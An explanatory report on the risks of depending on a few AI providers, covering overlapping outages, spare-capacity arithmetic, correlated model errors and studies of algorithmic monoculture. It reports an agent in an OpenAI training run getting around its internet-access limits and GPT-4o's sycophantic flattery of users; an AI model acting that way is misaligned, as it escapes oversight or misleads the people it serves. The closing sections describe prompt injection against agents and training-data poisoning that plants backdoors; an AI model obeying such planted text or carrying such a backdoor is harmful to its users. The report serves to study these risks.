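Replacing a faulty generation of accelerators could take most of a year. A model provider usually recovers from an outage within hours, but outages are much more common. The monitoring service Pulsetic counted more than 100 incidents involving OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT between mid-August and mid-November 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT Down*. Many were minor. UNN's *ChatGPT has experienced a major outage* (2026) reported further trouble on 25 November.

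A customer with a working backup can get through most of these incidents. The greater danger is that the backup fails at the same time, as it did for some customers on 3 September 2026. Providers can also choose to withdraw a service, and may never restore it.

### Rivals that share data centres

Akimitsu's concentration figures are equivalent to between eight and nine equal-sized model providers and about seven equal-sized cloud companies. They may make the supply of AI look safer than it is, because competing providers can rent the same data centres, sometimes from each other. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on infrastructure from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee.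 The owner is SpaceXAI (also called xAI), whose Grok models compete with Claude. If a customer keeps Grok as a backup for Claude, a fault in Memphis might affect both.

The failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 20 October 2025 shows how a small fault at a cloud provider can spread. Amazon traced it to the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in its Virginia region. One of several copies of this software running at once fell behind and applied an old set of addresses, which another copy then deleted as out of date. That left DynamoDB with no address, so other programs couldn't find it. Engineers restored the address by hand in about three hours, but AWS services that depended on DynamoDB, including the one that starts new virtual servers, took much of the day to recover.

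OpenAI had a similar problem on 23 July 2026. During routine network maintenance at its infrastructure provider, an automated system extended the work to more devices than intended, according to OpenAI (2026). This removed routes that carried traffic into and out of one region, and requests from ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and customers' own applications began to fail. OpenAI moved traffic elsewhere, and the provider reversed the change. The provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then switched on in other regions and blocked traffic there too. This prolonged the incident, which lasted nearly seven hours.

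### The morning of 3 September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed for some users on the same morning. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

The timeline below combines times and statements reported by WIRED with the companies' status updates, which Pulsetic copied in *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026) and *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026).

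| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:23 | Anthropic begins to report errors in several Claude models |
| 6:30 | SpaceXAI reports that it is investigating a Grok outage |
| 6:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause |
| 6:50 | Anthropic lists the affected models, which include its most capable ones |
| 7:43 | A routing error makes ChatGPT and Codex unavailable for some users |
| 7:58 | OpenAI opens an incident on its status page |
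| 8:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error |
| 8:25 | All but two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, are back to normal |
| 8:50 | OpenAI applies a mitigation for the errors on its status page |
| 9:06 | Anthropic deploys a fix for the remaining errors |
| 9:16 | Claude recovers |
| 9:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| 10:05 | SpaceXAI marks the Grok outage as resolved |

Sources disagree on when ChatGPT recovered. OpenAI said it fixed the routing error at 8:17, but its status page recorded a further period of errors, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). ITPro gives the recovery time as 9:15, while the status page gives it as 9:55. After that, OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex from a phone might need to pair it again.

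This uncertainty affects the estimate of how long all three services had problems at the same time. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated 93 minutes, measured from the start of the routing error to Claude's recovery. If ChatGPT's serious problems ended with the routing fix, the overlap was only 34 minutes. None of the three companies reported a complete loss of service for every user, so many people could probably still get answers from at least one of them.

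Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several providers, also had problems and blamed them on Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Access to several providers was evidently not enough to keep Cursor working normally. Some users reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm an outage. Its cloud service history showed no Gemini incident that day, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

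### Did one failure cause the others?

SpaceXAI said that an outage at its Memphis computing centre had caused Grok's problems. It also apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic is an obvious candidate for one of these partners because it rents capacity from SpaceXAI and its trouble began within minutes of Grok's. Anthropic described its outage as an infrastructure issue but did not name an outside supplier.

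The details are consistent with a shared cause but do not prove one. Claude's models recovered at different times, which could mean that Anthropic had lost some capacity and was moving work to other data centres, or that engineers were repairing an internal fault one model at a time. Anthropic reported problems seven minutes before SpaceXAI did, but this is weak evidence that its failure came first, because a company may not notice a fault immediately. AWS, Microsoft's cloud and Google's cloud reported no downtime, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were normal, which makes a failure at one of the largest shared suppliers less likely.

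Claude had errors again on 21 September, and user reports of trouble with Grok also rose briefly, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude down update*. This second coincidence makes a shared weakness slightly more likely, but Anthropic did not disclose the cause, and a brief rise in user reports doesn't confirm that Grok failed.

Some people on the social network X suggested that Claude and Grok users had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since ChatGPT's trouble began 80 minutes after Claude's. However, OpenAI blamed a routing error and said it fixed the error at 8:17, when Grok was still down and Claude had not fully recovered. If displaced users alone had caused the problem, correcting a route would not have removed them. Extra users might still have turned a small routing mistake into a larger outage, or contributed to the later errors. Minute-by-minute traffic figures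 from OpenAI could settle the question, but news reports from that day and the next did not include any.

A failure in Memphis that stopped both Claude and Grok would be a common-cause failure. If their users then overloaded ChatGPT, the failure would have spread by contagion. Moving Anthropic's work to a different data centre would help prevent the common-cause failure. To prevent contagion, ChatGPT would need more spare capacity or a way to limit new traffic.

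Chance is another possible explanation, and its likelihood depends heavily on what counts as an outage. Suppose three services have problems independently, each for 1 percent of the time. All three would then have problems at the same time for 0.01³ of the time, or about half a minute a year. If each has problems 8 percent of the time, the overlap rises to about four and a half hours a year. One monitoring service put Claude's uptime at 92.07 percent for the 30 days to 29 September, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude Down*, so 8 percent may be realistic if slight faults count. Serious outages are rarer, so three are less likely to coincide by chance. But they may also cluster in working hours, when demand is high and engineers are changing the software, which would make overlaps more common than this calculation suggests.

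### How much spare capacity switching needs

Whether or not it happened on 3 September, users who switch can overload the remaining providers. Suppose *n* providers have the same capacity, *C*, and each uses a fraction *u* of it. Their customers need *nuC* in total. If one provider fails and all its customers move, the others can serve everybody only if

*nuC* ≤ (*n* − 1)*C*, or *u* ≤ (*n* − 1)/*n*.

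If one of three providers with equal capacity fails, the other two can carry its load only if each provider normally runs at no more than 67 percent of capacity. If two fail, the limit is 33 percent.

| Number of equal providers | Highest safe use if one fails | Highest safe use if two fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | No provider left |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

If three providers can each handle 100 requests a second and normally receive 80, the failure of one raises the load on each of the other two to 120. If those two each serve 100 and reject the rest without losing capacity, one-sixth of all requests fail. That is half the failed provider's one-third share, but the failures now affect customers of all three companies, including those who never used the failed provider.

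The outcome could be much worse if the remaining providers can't reject requests cleanly. Retried requests could soon push the load on one of them well above 120 a second. If that provider also fails, the last one receives the whole market's 240 requests a second but can handle only 100.

OpenAI had a small version of this problem on 14 July 2026, although no rival had failed. According to OpenAI (2026), a configuration change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity, and existing safeguards didn't stop it. Those machines became overloaded, and some users couldn't load ChatGPT or sign in for about 40 minutes. OpenAI had enough capacity overall, since service recovered as soon as engineers restored the usual routing. Meeting the formula's condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient for safe switching.

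The formula also assumes that all providers are the same size. If they all use the same fraction *u* of their capacity and the largest has a share *s* of the total capacity, the others can take over its work only if *u* is no more than 1 − *s*. With shares of 60, 20 and 20 percent, the limit is 40 percent, compared with 67 percent for three equal providers.

On the other hand, some customers won't switch. They may have no contract with another provider, or they may decide to wait. If a fraction *a* of the failed provider's work moves to the others, the limit becomes

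*u* ≤ (*n* − 1)/(*n* − 1 + *a*).

Three providers running at 80 percent of capacity can just cope with the loss of one if half of its work moves to the other two. Ticong notes that an application tied to one provider can switch automatically only if failover software was set up in advance. Firms without this software lose service, but their work does not move to the remaining providers, which protects everyone else from overload. As more firms install it, the share of work that moves, *a*, rises and the work moves faster, so a market that coped with one outage might not cope with the next, even if its capacity and ordinary demand stay the same.

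Every provider also has a reason to keep too little spare capacity, because it has to pay for the idle accelerators while much of the benefit goes to its rivals' customers. Keeping them idle would cost even more during a chip shortage, because the same machines could earn money or train new models.

### Are outages becoming more common?

Ookla, the company behind the outage tracker Downdetector, tried to measure the trend using 3.72 million problem reports from US users over 471 days, from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. It counted a heavy disruption day each time a service's daily reports exceeded ten times that service's daily median for the whole period. Two services with heavy disruption on the same date count as two days.

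The four AI services in the study had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude had 39 of those 51 days, Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

Growth in the number of users explains part of this increase, but how much is unknown. Suppose one user in a thousand reports an outage, and a service's median is 100 reports a day. With 500,000 users, an outage produces 500 reports, which is five times the median and too few to count as a heavy disruption day. With two million users, the same outage produces 2,000 reports, which is enough to count. The service is still as reliable for each user, but an outage now affects more people.

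Claude's count is especially sensitive to this effect. Its users submitted almost no reports in early 2025 and began reporting steadily only in mid-July. If reports stayed near zero until then, 195 of the 471 days had almost none. The median day is the 236th-lowest, so it would fall among the quietest 15 percent of the days after mid-July. Ten times that low median could be fairly easy to reach by 2026.

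ChatGPT had four of the five days with the most reports for AI services, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, but its ordinary days also produce many reports, which raises its threshold. The figures of 39 and two therefore don't show that ChatGPT was about twenty times as reliable as Claude.

Leaving out Claude gives a more cautious estimate. The other three services had 12 heavy disruption days in the first quarter of 2026, at least double their count a year earlier, when all four services together had six. Growing use may explain some of that rise too, though probably less than for Claude. But ChatGPT's median number of daily reports was lower in April 2026 than in April 2025, which Ookla interprets as a sign that its reliability improved.

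The number of user reports also depends on which tracking website people visit. On 3 September, Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT worldwide, its highest total for the service in over a year. Pulsetic's pages show a peak of only 11 reports an hour for ChatGPT, compared with 185 for Claude. ChatGPT's outage therefore looks large on Downdetector and small on Pulsetic. The share of requests that fail, weighted by how many people send them, would be a better measure, but only the providers have complete data for it.

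Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) quotes Ookla analyst Luke Kehoe as saying that AI has become "a deeper single point of failure than cloud alone", because customers face both the cloud's failures and the model provider's. That description is too strong for a customer with a tested alternative, but depending on both systems does increase downtime. If a cloud works 99.9 percent of the time and a provider's own systems work 99.5 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, a service that needs both works about 99.4 percent of the time. The cloud adds nearly nine hours of downtime a year to the provider's own 44 or so.

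### When a provider withdraws access

A company can also lose a model because somebody decides to withdraw it. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. SpaceX, which owns OpenAI's competitor SpaceXAI, had bought Cursor. The decision affected programmers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor, even though they had done nothing wrong and OpenAI's systems had not failed.

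OpenAI did not plan to restore access, so waiting for the supplier to recover would not help. The length of the interruption depends on how long users need to switch and how much notice they get. With the 76 days' notice OpenAI proposed, a team that needs 30 days to test another model would lose no working time, while one that needs 120 days would have a 44-day gap. Some programmers could presumably keep the same model by moving to a different coding tool, but they would have to change how they work.

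Cursor had problems on 3 September because Grok and Claude failed together. In the long term, losing OpenAI's models would leave Cursor's users with fewer alternatives when other providers fail.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access, and the company stopped the run. OpenAI then said it would restrict its own use of its most capable models by pausing all other training, testing and running that involved tools, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Press reports described this mainly as a pause in training, so it is weak evidence about how customers would cope with losing a product they already use.

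The same kind of decision could be much more disruptive if it covered a widely used product. An agent that books freight or changes a database needs tools, so a model that can only answer questions would be a poor replacement. A safety pause could also begin with little or no notice and have no fixed end date, because the provider would have to find out what went wrong before lifting it. Customers could then find it hard to decide whether to wait or pay to switch. A provider might also hesitate to pause a dangerous model if it knew that many businesses would stop working.

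## When one model is wrong, and when different models are wrong together

Customers soon notice when a model provider goes offline, but they may take weeks to notice that a model's answers have become worse, and their backup does not switch on in the meantime. Using a different model from everyone else gives less protection than it seems to, because models from competing companies often make the same mistakes.

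### Faulty updates at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. One added a reward signal to training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

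OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the advance trial missed the fault because the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. By Sunday it knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore detected the fault about three days after release and fully reversed it after about five.

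OpenAI did not publish the share of requests that went to the faulty version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though some may have used other models.

Anthropic took much longer to find the faults that made Claude's answers worse that summer. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the faults to the systems that run the models.

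| Fault | Began | Models | Share of requests | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix released 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| A wrong setting produced stray Thai or Chinese characters and errors in code | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | Reversed 2 September |
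| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published | Reversed 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. On 12 September it announced that it had found the root causes, according to the status notices in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025).

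Several things delayed the diagnosis. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms differed between types of hardware, and the compiler bug could make the same prompt work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had inadvertently hidden that bug for months, until engineers removed the workaround in August, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

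Faults in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. About 30 percent of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. If Anthropic's software had misrouted just 0.8 percent of requests at random, a programmer who sent 50 would have had a one-in-three chance of having at least one misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of bad answers while others had none.

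Customers who bought Claude through another company's cloud had far less trouble. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's, and the stray characters did not appear on either. A second route to the same model would have been a useful backup against these faults. It would not help against a training mistake, such as the one in GPT-4o, if both routes supplied the same version.

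### How a better model can leave both firms worse off

Shared models can also do harm when they work as intended. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study firms that compete to hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff, whose mistakes are independent of other firms', or an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

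A simplified example shows how sharing a model can go wrong. Two firms each want to hire one person from a pool with one outstanding candidate and many ordinary ones. Each firm's staff recognise the outstanding candidate 50 percent of the time. The shared model recognises her 70 percent of the time, but when it misses her, both firms miss her.

| Methods | Each firm's chance of hiring her | Chance that either firm hires her |
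|---|---|---|
| Both use staff | 37.5% | 75% |
| One uses the model, the other uses staff | 52.5% with the model, 32.5% with staff | 85% |
| Both use the model | 35% | 70% |

Each firm does better with the model whatever its rival does. Adopting it raises a firm's chance from 37.5 to 52.5 percent if the rival relies on staff, and from 32.5 to 35 percent if the rival already has the model. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 35 percent chance instead of the 37.5 percent it had when neither used it. Their chances fall because the second firm to hire can no longer find somebody the first one overlooked.

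The example works only if the model's success rate is between 67 and 75 percent. Below that range, one firm would do better to keep its staff. Above it, the model is accurate enough to make up for the lost second opinion, so at 80 percent both firms gain by sharing the model.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version for two firms. For any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would do better without it. The proof requires two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

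These conditions hold in several, but not all, standard models of ranking errors. In one common model, sharing an algorithm has no effect beyond that of the algorithm's accuracy. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival than by using an independent one of equal accuracy.

The losses in the worked cases are mostly small. With three firms and four candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate that each firm averages a value of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it, a difference of about 0.2 percent. In a case with two firms and three candidates, the loss is about 4 percent. They can also construct cases in which the algorithm turns a gain into a loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare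 there. This mechanism alone is therefore unlikely to cause a crisis, but a loss of a fraction of a percent could go unnoticed for years.

### The same people rejected everywhere

A small average loss can hide a large loss for a few people. If one bank wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant can try another, but a second application is pointless if every bank makes the same mistake about her. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this with the ratio

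*H* = share of people whom every system fails / share expected if the systems failed independently.

Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants. If their mistakes were independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, of applicants would be wrongly rejected by all three. If the observed share is 2 percent, *H* is 2 divided by 0.1, or 20. Each lender's error rate is still 10 percent, so auditing the lenders one at a time would not reveal that their mistakes fall on the same applicants.

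Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared training data raises *H*. Using records such as German credit contracts and US census responses, they trained simple models to predict different facts about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. In one version all the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other each model learned from different records from the same source. The models that shared records generally failed the same individuals more often, although error rates were almost identical in the two versions. This overlap was much smaller when measured across racial groups than across individuals, so a check for group bias could miss it.

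Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs, models trained from scratch on a small dataset failed the same people more often than models built on a shared foundation model, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that the foundation model's much broader training data may have kept the applications from learning the small dataset's quirks. Failures overlapped more when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a final layer than when they retrained all of it.

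These were small experiments on prediction errors, and no real lender or employer took part. They support the concern about shared data more strongly than the broader claim that any shared model makes people's outcomes more alike.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Two experiments in 2025 measured how much language models from different companies agree when they are wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

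| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Coming from the same company raised two models' agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 points on HELM, after allowing for accuracy and the other features that Kim and colleagues measured. Buying from a second company therefore reduces the agreement, but most of it remains.

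A customer who uses one model to check another can also learn almost nothing. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although neither company had publicly stated a connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers subtract the agreement that would occur by chance:

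κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, if two models each get 90 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions right and their errors are independent, they would be expected to agree on 82 percent of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91 percent, κ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each possible answer.

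Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests, and harder questions explained little of the increase. They did not establish the cause. They found a stronger trend among models trained to follow instructions, though this analysis was preliminary. They also warn that a different basic design may not be enough to make models less alike.

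Similar mistakes are a particular problem for firms that use one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a smaller Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a Llama model as 67 percent correct, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent on the multiple-choice version of the same questions.

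Some of the agreement on wrong answers may come from the tests. A question may have one tempting wrong option that attracts people as well as models, or its answer key may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had apparently got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer because the test itself was flawed. Both 2025 experiments also relied largely on multiple-choice questions, whereas businesses mostly use models to write text or carry out tasks.

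*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) suggests that the problem persists. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 75 percent of the time and made unrelated mistakes, a majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a user without an answer key would not have known which one to trust.

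### Similar traders in a simulated market

Two models that get the same exam question wrong won't necessarily take the same harmful action. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested models as financial traders. They first gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied a share's recent price trend, its volatility, analysts' views and the gap between its price and its true value. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its orders.

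If a share costs $100 and is worth $120, any sensible trader has a reason to buy. The researchers therefore used a regression to remove the part of each model's orders that the gap between price and value explained, then measured how closely the remaining parts matched in each of the 21 possible pairs of models. More capable pairs matched more closely, whether the researchers measured capability by users' ratings (*p* = 0.001) or by a test of knowledge and reasoning (*p* < 0.001). Having the same provider made no statistically significant difference.

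The remaining part of a single model's orders had a variance of 0.021. Averaging across more models of this kind could not reduce that variance below 0.010, about half the single-model value, according to the formula for averaging correlated errors.

This evidence is weaker than the *p*-values make it look. Each model belongs to six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could affect six results. The part of the orders that the price gap does not explain is also not necessarily a mistake. Two competent traders who see the same trend and read the same analysts may reasonably place similar orders. Weaker models may also match less closely because they are more erratic.

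The result for providers is weaker still. The appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, but the paper describes the experiment as using seven. Any seven of those eight include only three pairs from the same provider, too few to rule out a modest effect like the one Kim and colleagues found among hundreds of models. Both results indicate that using models from different providers does not make their errors independent.

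Ross and colleagues then built a market with a single share and ran it for 100 rounds. The share's true value rose from 100 to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest placed random orders. The price rose when traders wanted to buy more than they wanted to sell, and fell when the reverse was true. The researchers ran each version five times and measured the average gap between the price and the true value.

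That distance shrank steadily as models replaced random traders. With only model traders, it was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously when the price was wrong. Similar behaviour helped in this market because the traders were all pushing the price in the right direction.

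In the last experiment, every model trader read the same eight comments in each round. When the comments mixed ordinary good and bad news, the models still priced the share better than random traders did. In the other version, all eight comments claimed that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told traders to use a lower one. A trader that took 25 percent off a value of 120 would get 90, so it would sell at 100 when it should buy.

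The pricing error now grew as more models joined. When all the traders were models, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100 percent with the ordinary comments to 68 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet.

The experiment shows that a market can fail when all its traders trust the same false information, but it exaggerates the likely effect. The comments were unanimous, never stopped and told the traders what to conclude. The comparison with random traders favours the random traders, because they don't read comments and so can't be misled by them. Testing human traders, or programs that ignored the comments, would have been more informative. The researchers ran each version only three times, and the traders included small, older models. A stronger model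 might have distrusted the comments, although Sonnet was misled most often.

The market also contained only one language model at a time, so the experiment couldn't show whether a mixture of models would have been safer, or whether similarity between models leads to larger pricing errors. The similarity between capable models and the fivefold to sevenfold error come from separate experiments, and nobody has yet shown that one causes the other.

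### When sharing a model helps

When many firms share a model, one correction can also reach all of them. Once OpenAI decided to reverse the GPT-4o update, it restored the earlier version for everyone in about a day. If thousands of firms had each taught their staff the same bad habit, each firm would have had to retrain them. But somebody has to find the fault before the correction can start, and Anthropic's routing fault lasted a month before the first fix. A correction also doesn't undo the decisions that customers have already made.

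The accuracy of AI models can matter more than their variety. Kim and colleagues used real résumés and job descriptions to simulate how firms would hire with different choices of model. When every firm used the same randomly chosen model, the best-qualified applicants were less likely to get jobs than under the other model-based methods. Firms hired best when they used the latest models from several companies, even though those models' mistakes were more alike than those of a random selection of models.

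Their results for applicants depend on the stage of hiring. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only 0.3 percent would get no interview. When the firms used randomly selected language models, about 20 percent got none. With one shared model and one job description, 75 percent would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter. Some of those left out may have been unsuitable for the job anyway. In a second simulation, where each firm could fill only one post, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all firms shared a model, because they could choose among several offers.

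Whether a shared model is worth the risk depends on how the harm grows as more firms fail together. Suppose each of 100 lenders has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a new kind of loan, independently of the others. A shared model would cut that chance to 5 percent, but whenever the model was wrong, all 100 lenders would be wrong together. The average number of mistakes would fall from ten to five, which would halve the average damage if each mistake did the same harm. But if the financial system can absorb 30 failed lenders and not 100, the independent lenders would almost never cause a crisis, while the shared model would cause one in 5 percent of cases.

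## Attacks that reach many users through one model or library

Accidental faults in a shared model appear at random and many do little harm, but an attacker can search for the most damaging fault and exploit it at the worst moment. An attacker has more to gain from this search when a product has more users, so popularity increases a product's risk.

### Why popular products attract attackers

Suppose an attack costs *C* to develop, works on all *K* users of a product and yields *v* from each of them. It pays once

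*K* · *v* > *C*.

If an attack on a product costs $1 million and yields $10 per user, it is profitable only when the product has more than 100,000 users. The customer who takes the product past that number puts all the other users at risk, but has no reason to consider this when choosing what to buy. Attackers may also want something other than money. One who wants to disrupt a country might value stopping one bank more than stopping thousands of households.

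Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, warned of this kind of risk when most computers ran Microsoft's Windows. In a passage quoted in *The Cost of Principle* (2003), they called for society to depend less on one operating system from one vendor, so that no attack could disrupt critical infrastructure "in a single blow". They also feared that Microsoft would use security worries to tie customers more closely to its products.

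An analyst named Gartenberg replied in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* that attackers would target any popular alternative. He noted that Macintosh users often had trouble with viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple had a double-digit market share. His argument fits the inequality, because a popular alternative also has a large *K*. But it doesn't address the worry that a single attack could disable most computers, since a Macintosh virus would have left Windows computers working.

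A stronger reply is that one large supplier can afford better security than many small ones. Suppose each user is worth $10 to an attacker. Ten products with 100,000 users each are then worth $1 million apiece, and all ten are worth attacking if each supplier's defences raise the cost of an attack only to $500,000. A single product with a million users is worth $10 million, but attacking it loses money if its supplier's bigger security team raises the cost to $12 million. An attacker who succeeds anyway reaches all million users at once, so concentration can make successful attacks rarer but the worst one larger.

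A single supplier can also make its copies differ. Microsoft announced in 2006 that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to make the system harder for viruses and worms to attack, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Geer felt vindicated by the change but insisted that the underlying risk was the same. A model provider that serves identical copies to every customer does not have this protection.

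### Malicious text read by agents

An AI agent may read web pages, emails and files that contain text written to change what the agent does. The model receives both the user's instructions and the document as text, so it can follow text in the document as if it came from the user. A single page with such text can affect every user whose agent reads it and reacts the same way.

*PoisonedRAG*, an experiment cited in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), attacked AI systems that look up documents before they answer. With five malicious documents per question, the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. However, each set of documents targeted one question, so corrupting the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions would take about 5,000 documents.

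A website owner can delete a malicious page within minutes of finding it, but AI agents remain vulnerable to the next one until the model provider or the agent's maker improves their defences.

### Corrupted training data

Model providers train their models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could publish text that gives a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated only by a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to corrupt.

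Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) challenged the assumption that attackers must poison a fixed share of a model's training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Adding 100 malicious documents did not reliably create a backdoor, but adding 250 did at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the greater amount of clean text.

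The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but not very dangerous. Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor.

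Newer evidence suggests that some backdoors do survive. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, corrupted 0.1 percent of the training text of three small models, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. They gave each agent 32 tries at every test request and counted how often it ran the attacker's command at least once. With the more effective of two triggers, the results were:

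| Model size (parameters) | Requests on which the attack worked at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

With the other trigger, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5 percent. Counting the best of 32 tries also makes the attack look more reliable than it is. If the tries were independent, an 8 percent chance of success on each would produce a 93 percent result. But an agent that handles thousands of requests a day gives an attacker many tries.

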